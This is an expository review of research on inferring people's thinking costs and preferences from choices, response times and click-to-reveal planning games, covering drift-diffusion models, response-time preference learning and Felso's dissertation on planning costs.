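The stakes method works only if people adjust how much they think to how much thinking helps. Psychologists have tested this with games in which players can rely on habit or on planning. A habitual player repeats choices that were rewarded before. A planning player works out where each choice leads and what reward is there now, which takes more effort but works better when things change. The researcher fits a weight w that ranges from 0 for pure habit to 1 for pure planning.

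Varying the stakes can separate the cost of planning from its value only in games where planning increases earnings. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes simulations of the most widely used game, in which players choose a spaceship, land on one of two planets and choose an alien there. Simulated players who always planned earned no more than those who never did. The value of planning in that game is therefore about zero, however much the experimenter multiplies the payoffs.

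Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, found that larger rewards made people plan more in a version of the task where planning was likely to earn more than habit, but not in a version where it wasn't. We would expect this if thinking has a cost. If people had a planning budget that ignored the stakes, larger rewards would not change how much they planned. If larger rewards made people more enthusiastic in general, they would plan more in both versions.

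The same researchers then varied the effort instead of the reward in *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*. Reaching a planet took one choice in some rounds and two in a row in others, with the same rewards at the end. The table gives the average w for the first choice.

| Experiment | People | One choice | Two choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two seconds to choose | 98 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
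| 2. Ten seconds, more training | 102 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 3. Planning earns nothing extra | 98 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 4. Planning earns nothing extra, ten seconds | 102 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

People planned less in the longer rounds in every experiment. To test whether they were unable to plan two choices ahead, the second and fourth experiments included occasional rounds with a 200-point prize on a named planet, far more than players could earn in any ordinary round. People took the right first step in 88% of the longer prize rounds in the second experiment, and those who made no mistakes in the prize rounds still planned less in ordinary long rounds. This suggests that they could plan but chose not to. However, the prize rounds were easier in that players didn't have to keep track of which planet was currently best.

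Comparing the second and fourth experiments tests how people respond to a change in the benefit of planning. When planning no longer earned anything extra, w fell by about 0.2 for the opening choices. But it stayed at 0.5 or above, whereas a player who weighed costs and benefits exactly would have stopped planning altogether. People may have kept planning because they had no way of knowing that it was pointless. If so, the analyst needs to know how much value people expect from thinking, which may differ from its true value.

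These experiments also cast doubt on the assumption about temperature. When the researchers let the temperature vary between kinds of round in the first experiment, it differed clearly between the opening choices of short and long rounds. The difference in w remained, at 0.70 against 0.49. An analyst who held the temperature fixed while measuring the cost itself might have made a larger error, because the temperature sets the scale of the cost.

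Kool and colleagues use the logic of the stakes method to interpret psychiatric symptoms. People with some symptoms plan less, which could mean that planning costs them more or that they value the rewards less. If they valued the rewards less, extra rewards should also increase their planning less. In earlier work by members of the group, extra rewards increased planning as much in people with these symptoms as in others, so the researchers suggest that the cost is higher in disorders such as obsessive-compulsive disorder. In terms of the straight line above, the slope is the same and the intercept is lower. The inference is reasonable as long as the cost doesn't rise with the reward, but nobody had independently measured the cost or the value to check it.

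*Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol* varied stakes and effort in the same game. Its 126 participants earned one or five points for each piece of treasure. In some blocks the spaceships kept their destinations, and in others a pair of them swapped destinations every 6 to 14 rounds, which made planning harder. Need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how inclined someone is to enjoy effortful thinking, did not explain why some people adjusted their planning more than others, so a questionnaire about it cannot replace measuring the cost of thinking.

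### A known fee and a very large prize

He, Jain and Lieder (2022), in *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*, came closest to varying stakes and fee together. They asked 208 people to guide a spider through a maze, where they could click to reveal any hidden reward. Each person played 35 rounds with either small rewards, between −6 and 6 points, or large ones, between −1,000 and 100. The fee for each click was 1 or 5 points.

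| Rewards | Average clicks, fee of 1 | Average clicks, fee of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.59 | 0.64 |
| Large | 5.69 | 5.58 |

The fee had a strong effect when the rewards were small and no detectable effect when they were large. Both results fit a person who weighs costs and benefits, since a click is worth far more than either fee when 1,000 points are at stake. The large-reward condition therefore provides almost no information about the temperature or about any thinking cost on top of the fee. Measuring these would require rewards between the two sizes.

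People didn't plan the right amount at first. Over the 35 rounds, clicks increased when the rewards were large and decreased when they were small. An analyst who used only the early rounds would overestimate the cost of thinking for the large-reward group and underestimate it for the small-reward group. The study by He and colleagues also left out 15 people who never clicked. Some of them may have ignored the instructions, but others may have been those who found thinking most costly. The researchers compared clicks under known rewards and a known fee, and did not estimate how much people disliked planning itself.

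If mistakes come from saving effort, large enough stakes should remove them, because the fixed effort of thinking becomes negligible beside the reward. Enke and colleagues tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023). They studied four well-known errors, including ignoring background frequencies when judging probabilities and letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Students worked for no bonus, an ordinary laboratory payment, or a payment about a hundred times larger, which was more than a month's income.

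The largest payment made students take about 40% longer, so they noticed the stakes and tried harder. Their answers improved slightly or not at all, and no error came close to disappearing, presumably because the students didn't know which step they were missing. A thinking cost can explain why someone skips a step they know how to take, but it doesn't explain these errors.

An analyst who applied the stakes formula to the students' answers would find a slope near zero, which would suggest that the students hardly cared about a month's income. The analyst would spot the mistake because the experimenter set the reward and everyone knows roughly what a month's income is worth. When the reward is unknown and has to be inferred, the analyst has no such figure for comparison, and a flat response to higher stakes could mean either that the person doesn't care or that they don't know how to do better.

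## What response times add to choices

In Enke and colleagues' Nairobi experiment, the clearest sign that the students cared about the largest payment was that they took longer to answer. An analyst who recorded only their answers would have missed this.

A single choice between two options reveals little about how strongly someone prefers the one they took, because it has only two possible results. Decision times vary continuously, so they can reveal more. People tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other, but they also decide faster when unwilling to think for long. To infer preferences from decision times, the analyst needs a model that includes both effects.

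### Evidence that drifts towards a boundary

The usual model of choices and response times is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. In this model, a person comparing two options keeps a running total of noisy evidence about which is better. The total starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at an average rate d, which depends on the difference in value. The person picks the better option if the total reaches +a, and the worse one if it reaches −a. The boundary a is how much evidence the person wants before stopping, and so determines how long they spend.

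If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the person picks the better option with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−2ad))

and takes an average time of

T = (a/d) tanh(ad)

where tanh(ad) is the same as 2p − 1.

Both formulas follow from short arguments. Let x be the running total. Over a brief interval h, the drift multiplies exp(−2dx) by exp(−2d²h), and the noise multiplies it by exp(2d²h) on average, so its average stays at its starting value of 1. At the end, x is either a or −a, which gives

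p exp(−2ad) + (1 − p) exp(2ad) = 1

and solving for p gives the first formula. For the second, the total gains d per unit of time, so on average it ends at dT. Its average end point is also pa − (1 − p)a, or a(2p − 1), and setting the two equal gives T.

If d is the difference in value, the first formula is the softmax rule with β = 2a. In this model, a high temperature means that the person stops after little evidence. Choices reveal only the product of a and d, so they can't distinguish the two people below.

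| Person | Drift d | Boundary a | Picks the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference, long deliberation | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Strong preference, short deliberation | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |

We can use response times to separate d from a. We get ad from p, since ad is half the log-odds of picking the better option. We get d/a from p and T together, since d/a = (2p − 1)/T. Multiplying ad by d/a gives d², and dividing ad by d/a gives a². For the first person, ad = 0.5 and d/a = 0.46/0.92 = 0.5, so d = 0.5 and a = 1.

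Response times are also useful when a person nearly always makes the same choice. If a = 1, someone with d = 3 picks the better option 99.8% of the time, and someone with d = 6 does so almost without exception. Each would probably make the same choice a hundred times in a row, but the first person would take twice as long on average.

### From the boundary to a thinking cost

The boundary is not itself a thinking cost, but we can convert it into one if we assume that the person sets it sensibly. Suppose they know that one option is better by d but not which one, and that each unit of time costs them c. They should choose the boundary that minimises the expected loss from mistakes plus the cost of time, d(1 − p) + cT. Setting the derivative to zero gives

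c = d³ / [2ad + sinh(2ad)]

For the two people in the table, the cost of thinking, c, is about 0.06 and 0.46. The same 73% can therefore come from someone with little to gain and a low cost of thinking, or from someone with twice as much to gain and a cost about eight times as high.

This works for the cost of time spent deliberating, but not for the cost of a step that the person decides against. In the two-option example, suppose the person uses the same process to decide whether to look at B, with the net value of looking as the drift. The people with v = 8 and v = 6 have the same net value, so they take the same time to decide. The analyst could infer β from the times, as from a fee in the previous section, but would still need to vary the stakes to separate v from c.

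Habits are a worse problem. A driver who has never compared two roads may promptly take the slower one every day. In the standard model, only a strong preference produces choices that are both fast and consistent, so response times would make the analyst even more confident that he prefers that road. A modified model can represent a habit or bias by starting the running total closer to one boundary. *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (2016) proves that when the total starts midway between the boundaries, the average response time is the same whichever option the person picks. Picking the usual option faster than the alternative therefore suggests that the total started closer to the usual option's boundary. But a driver who always takes the same road leaves no other choices to compare, so the analyst would need other evidence, such as a record of which routes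 he looked up.

### Preferences without assumptions about noise

The formulas above assume a particular kind of noise. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) asked in *Time Will Tell* what an analyst could infer without such an assumption. Suppose the values of two options fluctuate, so that x is better by 1 on 60% of occasions and y is better by 3 on the other 40%. Someone who picks the better option each time will usually pick x, even though y is better by 0.6 on average. An analyst who has only the choices and assumes symmetric noise would wrongly infer that the person values x more on average.

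Alós-Ferrer and colleagues replace assumptions about the noise with one about time: the larger the difference in value on a given occasion, the faster the choice. Psychologists have found this pattern in tasks ranging from comparing numbers to picking favourite colours. In the example, it would make every choice of y faster than every choice of x, which would alert the analyst. Their condition for concluding that x is at least as good as y is

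F_y(t) ≤ [p/(1 − p)] F_x(t) for every time t

Here p is the share of choices that go to x, and F_x(t) is the fraction of those choices made within time t. Multiplying both sides by 1 − p shows that the condition means that, for every t, the person chooses x within time t at least as often as y.

The condition allows choices of y to be somewhat faster than choices of x when x is chosen clearly more often. If p is 60% and half of the choices of x take less than a second, those fast choices make up 30% of all occasions. Fast choices of y can then also make up to 30% of all occasions, which is three quarters of the choices of y. This allowance disappears as p approaches 50%.

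Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proved that the condition recovers every preference correctly if the data come from a drift-diffusion model, including one whose boundaries move closer together over time. For fixed boundaries the result is modest, because response times have the same distribution for both options and the condition amounts to inferring that the person prefers what they choose more than half the time. The condition is useful because it lets the analyst check for lopsided noise that would make this inference wrong.

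If the noise is symmetric, response times also allow predictions about pairs the person has never faced. Suppose someone usually picks z over both x and y. We can infer which of x and y they prefer by comparing the (1 − p)/p percentile of the times for choosing z in each pair, where p is the probability of choosing z. If z beats x 80% of the time, this is the 25th percentile, and if z beats y 60% of the time, it is the 67th. If the first of these times is longer, x is closer in value to z than y is, so the person prefers x to y. Comparing average times instead can give the wrong answer.

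Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied these tools to experimental data and reported "remarkable prediction accuracy", which supports the link between response time and value. But predicting choices successfully does not test whether the inferred preferences match the true ones, and the method does not estimate a thinking cost.

### How people interpret a fast choice

People also tend to infer weaker preferences from slower choices. Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, showed 415 participants videos of someone choosing between two bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. Participants rated the strength of the person's preference from 0 (none) to 50 (strong), and their ratings fell by about 2.9 points for each extra second the person took. About one in ten participants ignored the time and always gave the maximum rating.

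In a second experiment, the person in the video picked A over B after 3 seconds and A over C after 9. The choices alone don't show whether the person prefers B or C, but the longer decision suggests that C is closer to A in value. The 478 participants predicted that the person would pick C over B, though they moved the slider only 8 points from the midpoint towards C. They moved it 22 to 25 points when the choices alone showed which option the person preferred.

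A quick choice is ambiguous in the same way as the 73% in the table. Someone with no preference and a boundary of 0.5 takes 0.25 units of time on average. So does someone with a boundary of 1 and a very strong preference (d = 4). Many choices would distinguish them, since the first person picks at random, but one choice would not. Gates and colleagues therefore told participants whether the person was feeling careful or careless. In all three versions of this experiment, participants inferred a stronger preference when the choice was faster and when the person was more careful. Their model also predicted that speed would matter more when the person was careful, but this effect was statistically significant in only one version.

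The model inferred preferences from a drift and boundary that the researchers fitted to the participants' own answers. The researchers had staged the choices, so there was no true preference to recover. Scimex's *We can guess the choices of others* describes a 2024 study in which predictions could be checked against a person's actual decisions. Observers watched someone decide how to divide money and learned to predict the decisions from the options and response times alone, although they did better when they also saw the decisions.

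### Response times in preference learning

AI developers face the same problem when they ask people which of two answers is better and fit a reward to their choices. The standard method uses only the choices and assumes that everyone shares one reward. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how response times could help when people disagree and the analyst sees only one choice from each person.

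Suppose everyone has a boundary of 2. 40% of people strongly prefer answer x, with a drift of 1.5 towards it, and the other 60% slightly prefer y, with a drift of 0.5 towards it. The average drift is 0.3 towards x, but only 47% of choices go to x, so the standard method ranks y higher. The people who prefer x take 1.3 units of time on average and the others take 3.0, which shows that the preference for x is stronger.

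The analyst needs to know the boundary to convert these times into drifts, and Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the fastest responses. Over a very short time h, a drift of d moves the total by dh, while the noise moves it by about √h, which is much larger. The number of extremely fast responses therefore depends mostly on the distance to the boundary and hardly at all on preferences. Once the boundary is known, a formula turns each choice and time into an estimate of that person's drift. These estimates are noisy, but their average approaches the true average as the number of people grows.

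In simulations with known preferences, the error of the new method kept falling as the data grew, while the error of the choice-only method levelled off. This test compared estimates directly with true values, but the simulated people followed the model that the method assumed. The researchers then used 13,793 real choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later to estimate the average weights that 98 people gave to money and delay. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the target (1 means the same direction) was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993 to 0.994 without them.

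The angular error fell from between 6 and 7 degrees to less than 4, which is a real gain, although both methods were already close to the target. The researchers also derived the target from choices, by fitting a choice-only model to each person and averaging the results. Such a model estimates the product of preference and boundary, so if some people deliberated more than others, the target gives their preferences too much weight. Agreement with this target is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with an independently known reward.

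Related work makes stronger theoretical claims but also relies on stronger assumptions. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) derives an error bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model given only a new person's choices cannot always adapt to that person's reward, and that adding response times solves the problem. Its simulated people all have boundaries at ±½. With a = ½, the ratio (2p − 1)/T equals 2d, so adding times reveals the reward directly. But this assumes that everyone deliberates equally, and an analyst trying to separate the cost of thinking from low value would most want to test that assumption.

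### Skill, reading time and changing boundaries

Gates and colleagues write drift as the difference in value times a multiplier for how sensitive the person is to that difference. Someone might have a multiplier of 2 and a value difference of 0.5 when choosing between two familiar drinks, but a multiplier of 0.5 and a value difference of 2 when choosing between two unfamiliar dishes. The drift is 1 in both cases, so with the same boundary, the model predicts the same pattern of choices and response times.

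If the multiplier is constant, the analyst can still compare the person's preferences with one another, and could calibrate the multiplier using choices between known sums of money. But familiarity varies from one pair to the next, and choices about money won't show how well someone knows the dishes. A low multiplier also means that the person needs more time to learn the same amount, which is one form of the cost of thinking. The analyst cannot use response times to tell this kind of cost apart from a small difference in value.

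Response times also include the time people spend reading the question and pressing the button. If the second person in the table takes 0.5 units to read the question, their average response time rises from 0.23 to 0.73. An analyst who treats all of that time as deliberation gets d = 0.56 and a = 0.89 instead of d = 1 and a = 0.5, so the person with a strong preference looks almost like the one with a weak preference.

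*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) deals with this by including a fixed reading time in its model. Echenique and colleagues show that even a small constant delay ruins their original estimate of the boundary, because it removes the fastest responses. Their corrected version also estimates the delay but requires it to be the same for everyone.

That is unlikely when people compare texts of different lengths. For this case, Echenique and colleagues suggest adding a feature to the drift for how hard the answers are to compare. This may predict response times better, but it adds a weight for reading effort to the weights that are supposed to represent preferences. If the analyst later removes that weight, a real dislike of long answers may disappear with it.

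The boundary can also change, particularly with the stakes. Suppose doubling the payoffs raises someone's drift from 0.5 to 1, and they respond by raising their boundary from 1 to 1.5. They now pick the better option 95% of the time, and their average time rises from 0.92 to 1.36. An analyst who uses only choices and assumes the temperature hasn't changed would infer a drift of 1.5. Someone who assumes slower choices always mean weaker preferences would conclude that the drift had fallen. An analyst who used both choices and times, and fitted each stake level separately, would recover both changes.

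This solution needs repeated choices by the same person at each level. With only one choice per person, Echenique and colleagues have to assume that everyone has the same boundary, though they recognise that people may differ in caution. Even a well-measured boundary may not reflect the cost of time. Gates and colleagues cite experiments in which people with a fixed total time spent too long on choices between similar options, and earned more when the researchers imposed a cutoff. An analyst who assumed that these people had set their boundaries sensibly would get too low a cost of time from the formula for c.

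## What happened when cost and value explanations were fitted to the same people

Response times show only how long people think. Experimenters can see more of the process by hiding the payoffs and making people click to reveal them, as in the games that He and colleagues and Dubey and colleagues used. Felso, Jain and Lieder (2020), in *Measuring the costs of planning*, applied inverse planning to such clicks to explain present bias, the tendency to neglect the long-term consequences of one's actions. They proposed that this happens because looking further ahead takes more and more effort, whereas the usual explanation is that people care less about later rewards. They reported that a higher cost of considering future outcomes may be associated with both present bias and acting without planning.

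In the doctoral dissertation *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs* (2024), Felso turned this idea into a method for measuring each person's thinking costs and tried it on more than 1,100 people. For 122 of them, Felso also fitted a rival model in which later payoffs matter less to people, which makes this the most direct human test of cost against value. But Felso set the payoffs, so neither model had to infer an unknown reward. The unknowns were the thinking costs and, in the rival model, how strongly people responded to the known payoffs.

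### Paying to see what lies ahead

The player moves a spider from the middle of a web to its edge in three steps and collects the gain or loss at each location on the way. The amounts are hidden, but until the spider first moves, the player can click on locations to reveal them for 1 game dollar each. The four possible amounts at each location are equally likely: ±2 and ±4 at the first step, ±4 and ±8 at the second, and ±24 and ±48 at the edge.

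Before any clicks, every path is worth 0 on average. If the player reveals a location at the edge, half the time it shows a gain, which averages 36. Otherwise the player can take a different path, so the click raises the expected result by 18. By the same calculation, a click is worth 3 at the second step and 1.5 at the first, so a good player starts at the edge. Felso used myopic values like these throughout, which count only the next click. A myopic planner already tends to stop too soon, so the fitted costs are probably too low.

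Felso then gave each click a cost with five parts. Each part has its own weight, which can differ from person to person.

| Part of the cost | Amount for one click, before weighting |
|---|---|
| Depth | 1, 2 or 3, for a location one, two or three steps from the start |
| Effort | 1 for every click |
| Distance | Distance on the screen from the previous click |
| Non-forward search | 1 if the location before it on the path is still hidden |
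| Non-backward search | 1 if the locations after it are still hidden (never charged at the edge) |

Felso hoped to use the depth weight as a measure of short-sightedness. Distance stands for the physical effort of moving the mouse. The last two weights describe people who prefer to work outwards from the start or inwards from the edge.

The model player chooses between clicking and stopping using a softmax over value minus cost. For each real player, Felso calculated how probable the observed clicks were under 31,104 combinations of settings, with six values from 0 to 10 for each weight and four temperatures. Felso treated all the combinations as equally plausible beforehand, so the best estimate was the combination that made the clicks most probable. Felso used only the last 20 of the 40 rounds because the model assumes that players already know which payoffs are possible.

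### How one kind of cost passes for another

If a player inspects only the edge of the web, each click costs three times the depth weight plus the effort weight, leaving aside the other three costs. This cost is 7.5 with a depth weight of 2.5 and no effort cost, and also with an effort weight of 7.5 and no depth cost, so the net value is 10.5 in both cases. A click at the first step is worse under the second setting (−6) than under the first (−1), but a player who chooses carefully would avoid it under either.

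If depth is the only cost, a careful player looks at the edge or doesn't look at all. At a depth weight of 5, a click at the edge still has a net value of 3, while a click at the first step has −3.5. At 7.5, both values are negative and the player should stop. To explain someone who inspects only nearby locations, the model needs another cost or a high temperature.

Distance on the screen can account for what looks like a cost of depth, because the deeper locations at the edge are also further away. Felso acknowledges that this layout makes mental and physical costs hard to separate, and that anyone who follows the best strategy should appear to have little of either. Felso suggests placing the locations so that depth and distance no longer go together, or letting people reveal payoffs by voice. This might not be enough, since Bustamante and colleagues (2023) found that mental and physical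 effort were highly correlated even in a foraging task that confounds them less.

Even the overall size of the costs is ambiguous because, as with Caplin and Dean's prizes, the fitted costs depend on how much the player values the money. If two players find thinking equally unpleasant but one cares half as much about the money, that player's fitted cost weights will be twice as high. A high weight can therefore mean that the player finds thinking unpleasant or cares little about the bonus. Players earned 1 cent for every 5 game dollars, so the largest payoff in the web was worth less than 10 cents.

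### The best model for the group was not the best for individuals

In Experiment 1, Felso compared 33 models on the clicks of 122 people. One model had people clicking at random, and the others covered every subset of the five costs, including a model with only the fee. The pooled comparison gave everyone the same model and penalised extra parameters. The model with all five costs was favoured over the others by a log Bayes factor of at least 156 (a value of 10 means odds of about 22,000 to 1).

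Felso then allowed different people to follow different models and estimated how many people each model explained best. The model with only a distance cost best explained the most people (19%), followed by the model with only an effort cost (16%). The full model was expected to best explain 0.03 of the 122 people. Felso's estimates add up to about 105 people for models with one or two costs, about 77 for models that include a distance cost, and only about 20 for models that include a depth cost.

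The two comparisons are compatible. If some people mind moving the mouse and others mind every click, a single model for everybody needs both costs even if no individual has both. The pooled margin also grows as people are added, and reached about 1,097 in a later study with 710 people. The pooled margin is good evidence that people differ in more than one way, but not that each person weighs five costs. Felso kept the full model so that the same measure could apply to everyone.

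Felso also fitted the models to 116 people from an earlier study by He and colleagues, who had played with different payoffs. The full model again performed best in the pooled comparison, but the average weight on non-backward search differed with the payoffs. It was 4.3 in Experiment 1, where the large payoffs were at the edge and working backwards was the best strategy, 1.2 where the large payoffs were at the first step, and 2.1 where payoffs were the same size everywhere.

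These were different people, but there is no obvious reason why one group should find it harder to work forwards than another. More likely, players had adapted to the payoffs in ways that the myopic values and the softmax didn't fully capture, and the cost weight accounted for the rest. If so, part of this "cost" reflects the benefit of looking in the right place first.

### Recovering weights from simulated players

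To test parameter recovery, Felso simulated 20 rounds for each of the 122 fitted players and refitted the model to the simulated rounds. The rank correlations between true and recovered values were 0.54 for effort, 0.69 for non-forward search, 0.71 for non-backward search, 0.77 for depth, 0.88 for distance and 0.99 for temperature. At least half of the people in Experiment 1 had a fitted depth weight of 0, so the correlation for depth partly reflects how well the fitting separated people with some depth cost from people with none.

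The method's 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, so they did not understate its uncertainty. The intervals were wide for effort and non-backward search, averaging 4.5 and 6.6 units on a scale from 0 to 10. They were narrower for depth and distance, averaging 2.3 and 2.0.

Model recovery was poor. Felso generated data from the three models that had done best in the pooled comparison: the full model, one without the effort cost, and one without the depth cost. When the full model ranked first, the data were almost equally likely to have come from any of the three. Among the ten models that had explained the most individuals, the comparison reliably identified data from the single-cost models, but from only one of the two-cost models.

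In this test, Felso simulated only 10 rounds per player, half as many as the real fits used, which made the task harder. Felso also scored the test with the method that allows people to differ, so it doesn't directly measure how reliable the pooled comparison is. Still, if the analyst can't tell whether simulated players have a depth cost, an estimate of a real player's depth cost depends heavily on the decision to include one in the model.

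### Imposing a cost on real people

Simulated players follow the model by construction. To test the method on real people, Felso made thinking more costly by a known amount. After each click, 335 people had to wait before they could click again or move the spider. The wait in seconds was

wait = a × depth + b

where a was 0, 2, 5 or 10 and b was 2, 5 or 10, depending on the person's group. Someone with a = 5 and b = 2 waited 7 seconds after a click at the first step, 12 at the second and 17 at the edge. Everyone also played 15 rounds without any waiting, which gave a baseline.

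The depth delay changed behaviour as intended. The share of clicks at the edge fell from 75% without the delay to 57% with it, and it fell more for people with a larger *a*. The fixed delay worked less well. People clicked less when they had to wait (1.7 times per round instead of 3.6), but those with a larger *b* didn't click noticeably less than those with a smaller *b*.

The fitted weights moved in the right direction, with the average depth weight rising from 1.07 to 1.61 and the average effort weight from 1.78 to 4.01. If the groups were about equal in size, this works out to 0.13 units of depth weight per second of a and 0.39 units of effort weight per second of b. A second of waiting should be equally annoying whichever term produced it, so the method probably attributed some of the depth delay to effort. The distance weight also rose, although the layout of the web hadn't changed.

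Felso used a regression on each person's fitted weights and temperatures, with and without waiting, to estimate how long that person had been made to wait. The regression explained about 13% of the variation in a and none in b. For people left out of the regression, the typical error for a was 4.0. With groups of equal size, guessing the average a for everyone would give a typical error of 3.8. A separate test found that the regression's errors for a were smaller than expected by chance, so the fits contain some information about a person's depth cost, but too little to estimate it accurately.

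Felso then tested whether the regression could do an easier task, sorting people into high and low imposed costs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for the two groups, was 70% for depth and 51% for effort, where guessing scores 50%. Felso notes that 70% may underestimate the method, since that score also depends on how well the waiting times worked and on the regression.

The dissertation's abstract describes this result differently, stating that individual differences in the depth weight "can be reliably recovered for around 70% of people". The figure is the accuracy of a high-or-low judgement, made by a regression trained on people whose imposed costs were known. It doesn't mean that the method gives a trustworthy measurement for seven people in ten, because a method that always classified 40% of people correctly and guessed at random for the rest would also score about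 70%, and nobody could tell which people belonged to the 40%.

Felso also knew only the length of each wait, not what the person lost by waiting. Someone who reads messages while waiting loses less than someone who stares at the screen. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be real differences between people, but the experiment can't show how many.

Felso looked for confirmation outside the game in a study of 710 people. They played the game, answered questionnaires about planning, considering future consequences, psychiatric symptoms and several other traits, and took a short reasoning test of how well they resisted intuitive but wrong answers. The fitted weights and temperature didn't significantly improve the prediction of any of the 15 scores beyond age, gender and a measure of intelligence. The study had about a 97% chance of detecting an effect of the modest size that Felso had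 specified in advance. The number of clicks at each step did help to predict scores on the reasoning test.

Felso wanted a behavioural measure partly because people may describe their own planning inaccurately. Felso also points out that nobody had checked whether a person's fitted costs stay the same from day to day. Until someone does, the weights are best read as describing how a person played this game on one occasion.

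### A rival explanation in terms of value

A reviewer suggested to Felso that people might plan less because the payoffs mattered less to them. Felso tested this by adding two parameters to the five costs. One is a discount factor γ, which multiplies payoffs at the second step by γ and payoffs at the edge by γ². The other is an exponent κ that bends the value of money, so that a payoff of r feels like

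U(r) = sign(r) × |r|^κ

With κ = 0.5, for example, a gain of 48 feels like 6.9 and a gain of 4 feels like 2. Large payoffs lose most of their advantage, which removes most of the reason to inspect the edge.

Discounting can look much like a depth cost. With γ = 0.75, a click at the edge is worth 18 × 0.75² = 10.1. With a depth weight of 2.5 and no discounting, the same click has a net value of 10.5. The two explanations differ at the first step, where a click is worth 1.5 to the discounter but has a net value of −1 for the person with the depth cost. An analyst can use this difference only if the player makes enough nearby clicks.

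The spider's route would be better evidence. Suppose a player has revealed two paths, one with rewards of 4, 8 and 24, and the other with rewards of −2, −4 and 48. Someone who only dislikes looking ahead should take the second path, because they have already looked and its rewards total 42 instead of 36. Someone who discounts later rewards with γ = 0.5 should take the first, because they value it at 14 and the second at 8. Felso's likelihood covers the clicks and the decision to stop, but not the player's choice of route, so the fit did not use this evidence.

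The model with both cost and value parameters fitted better than the five-cost model, by a log Bayes factor of at least 63. Fit had been the criterion for choosing among the cost models, and by that criterion the larger model was the better choice. But Felso also simulated players with each person's fitted settings and compared the simulated clicks with the person's own. For clicks at the edge, the correlation was 0.23 for the larger model and 0.59 for the five-cost model. Felso therefore kept the five-cost model.

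The two results can disagree because the fit measures how well a model predicts each click given everything the player has already revealed. In a simulation, the model generates every click itself, so small errors in the early clicks change all the later ones. A model can therefore predict a person's next click well but still reproduce whole rounds poorly.

The weak correlation is a good reason not to use the larger model to measure people, but it isn't evidence that people value all the payoffs at face value. Felso estimated eight settings (five costs, two value parameters and a temperature) per person from 20 rounds, and a few bad estimates could spoil the simulations even if the general idea were right. The simulations also failed to distinguish between the best cost models, including one with a depth cost and one without. The best-fitting model included both costs and value parameters,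 so its fit doesn't show that value explains the clicks better than cost. Testing that would require comparing a model with discounting but no depth cost to one with a depth cost but no discounting, and checking their simulated behaviour in the same way. Felso reports no such simulations.

Literal discounting is also implausible here, because the three steps are only moments apart and the bonus comes at the end. Felso suggests that γ might reflect doubts about whether the game will continue. It could equally reflect forgetting or a depth cost of a different shape. The better fit shows that the five costs missed some pattern in the clicks, but the name of the parameter that captured it is little evidence of the cause.

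### Losses that stop people from looking further

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had earlier compared a limit on planning with a difference in value as explanations, using a task in which their predictions differ more. The 46 volunteers moved between six states by pressing one of two buttons. They had already learned the fixed gain or loss for each move, and had to earn as much as possible in two to eight moves. With eight moves, there are 256 possible sequences. On half of the trials, they had to choose the whole sequence before making the first move.

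The largest gain was 140, and it often came right after a large loss. Huys and colleagues suspected that people "prune" at such losses, meaning they stop evaluating a sequence when they reach one. The obvious alternative is loss aversion, in which people consider the whole sequence but give losses more weight than gains of the same size. If someone avoids a loss of 100 followed by a gain of 140, they may not have considered the gain, or they may have considered it and given the loss more weight.

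One such choice can't distinguish the two explanations, but varying what follows the loss can. Suppose one person stops thinking at a large loss half the time, so on average they count half of what comes after it. Another counts everything but feels large losses 1.7 times as strongly.

| What follows a loss of 100 | Actual total | Value with pruning | Value with loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gain of 140 | 40 | −30 | −30 |
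| Nothing | −100 | −100 | −170 |
| A loss of 20 | −120 | −110 | −190 |

Both people dislike the first sequence equally. When nothing follows the loss, only the loss-averse person finds it worse than it is. Pruning makes the last sequence look slightly better than it is.

Huys and colleagues also varied the size of the large loss, which was 140, 100 or 70 for different groups. At 140, pruning doesn't lower the best total a person can reach, because an equally good sequence always avoids the loss. At 100 pruning does lower that total, and at 70 it lowers it more. A person who weighs the effort of thinking against its benefit should prune less when pruning lowers the total more.

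The researchers fitted several models, including a planner that searched every sequence of moves to the end. This planner gave the chosen move the higher value 77% of the time. Allowing the search to stop with some probability at each step improved the fit, and allowing a different probability after large losses improved it further. The best model also included an attraction to states that had often led to rewards, and it predicted 91% of choices correctly. For 40 of the 46 people, the estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere.

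To test loss aversion, Huys and colleagues fitted a separate weight for each person and each size of gain and loss. These weights did poorly as a replacement for pruning. Adding pruning to the model with free weights improved the fit by more than enough to justify the extra parameters, but adding the free weights to the best pruning model did not improve it enough to justify theirs. This comparison is more informative than Felso's because it shows what each explanation adds once the other is in the model.

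In the model that included both pruning and loss aversion, people still gave the large loss about 1.4 times the weight of an equal gain. An analyst who left out pruning would have attributed some of the neglected gains to a dislike of losses, and one who left out loss aversion might have overestimated pruning.

The extra attraction to familiar states can also look like a value that people don't hold. From one state, people could lose 20 and then reach the gain of 140, and they did so 90% of the time when they had at least two moves left. With only one move left, they couldn't reach the gain, and the other button would have gained them 20, yet they still chose the loss about 40% of the time. Someone who explained every choice by reward would conclude that they liked the state itself.

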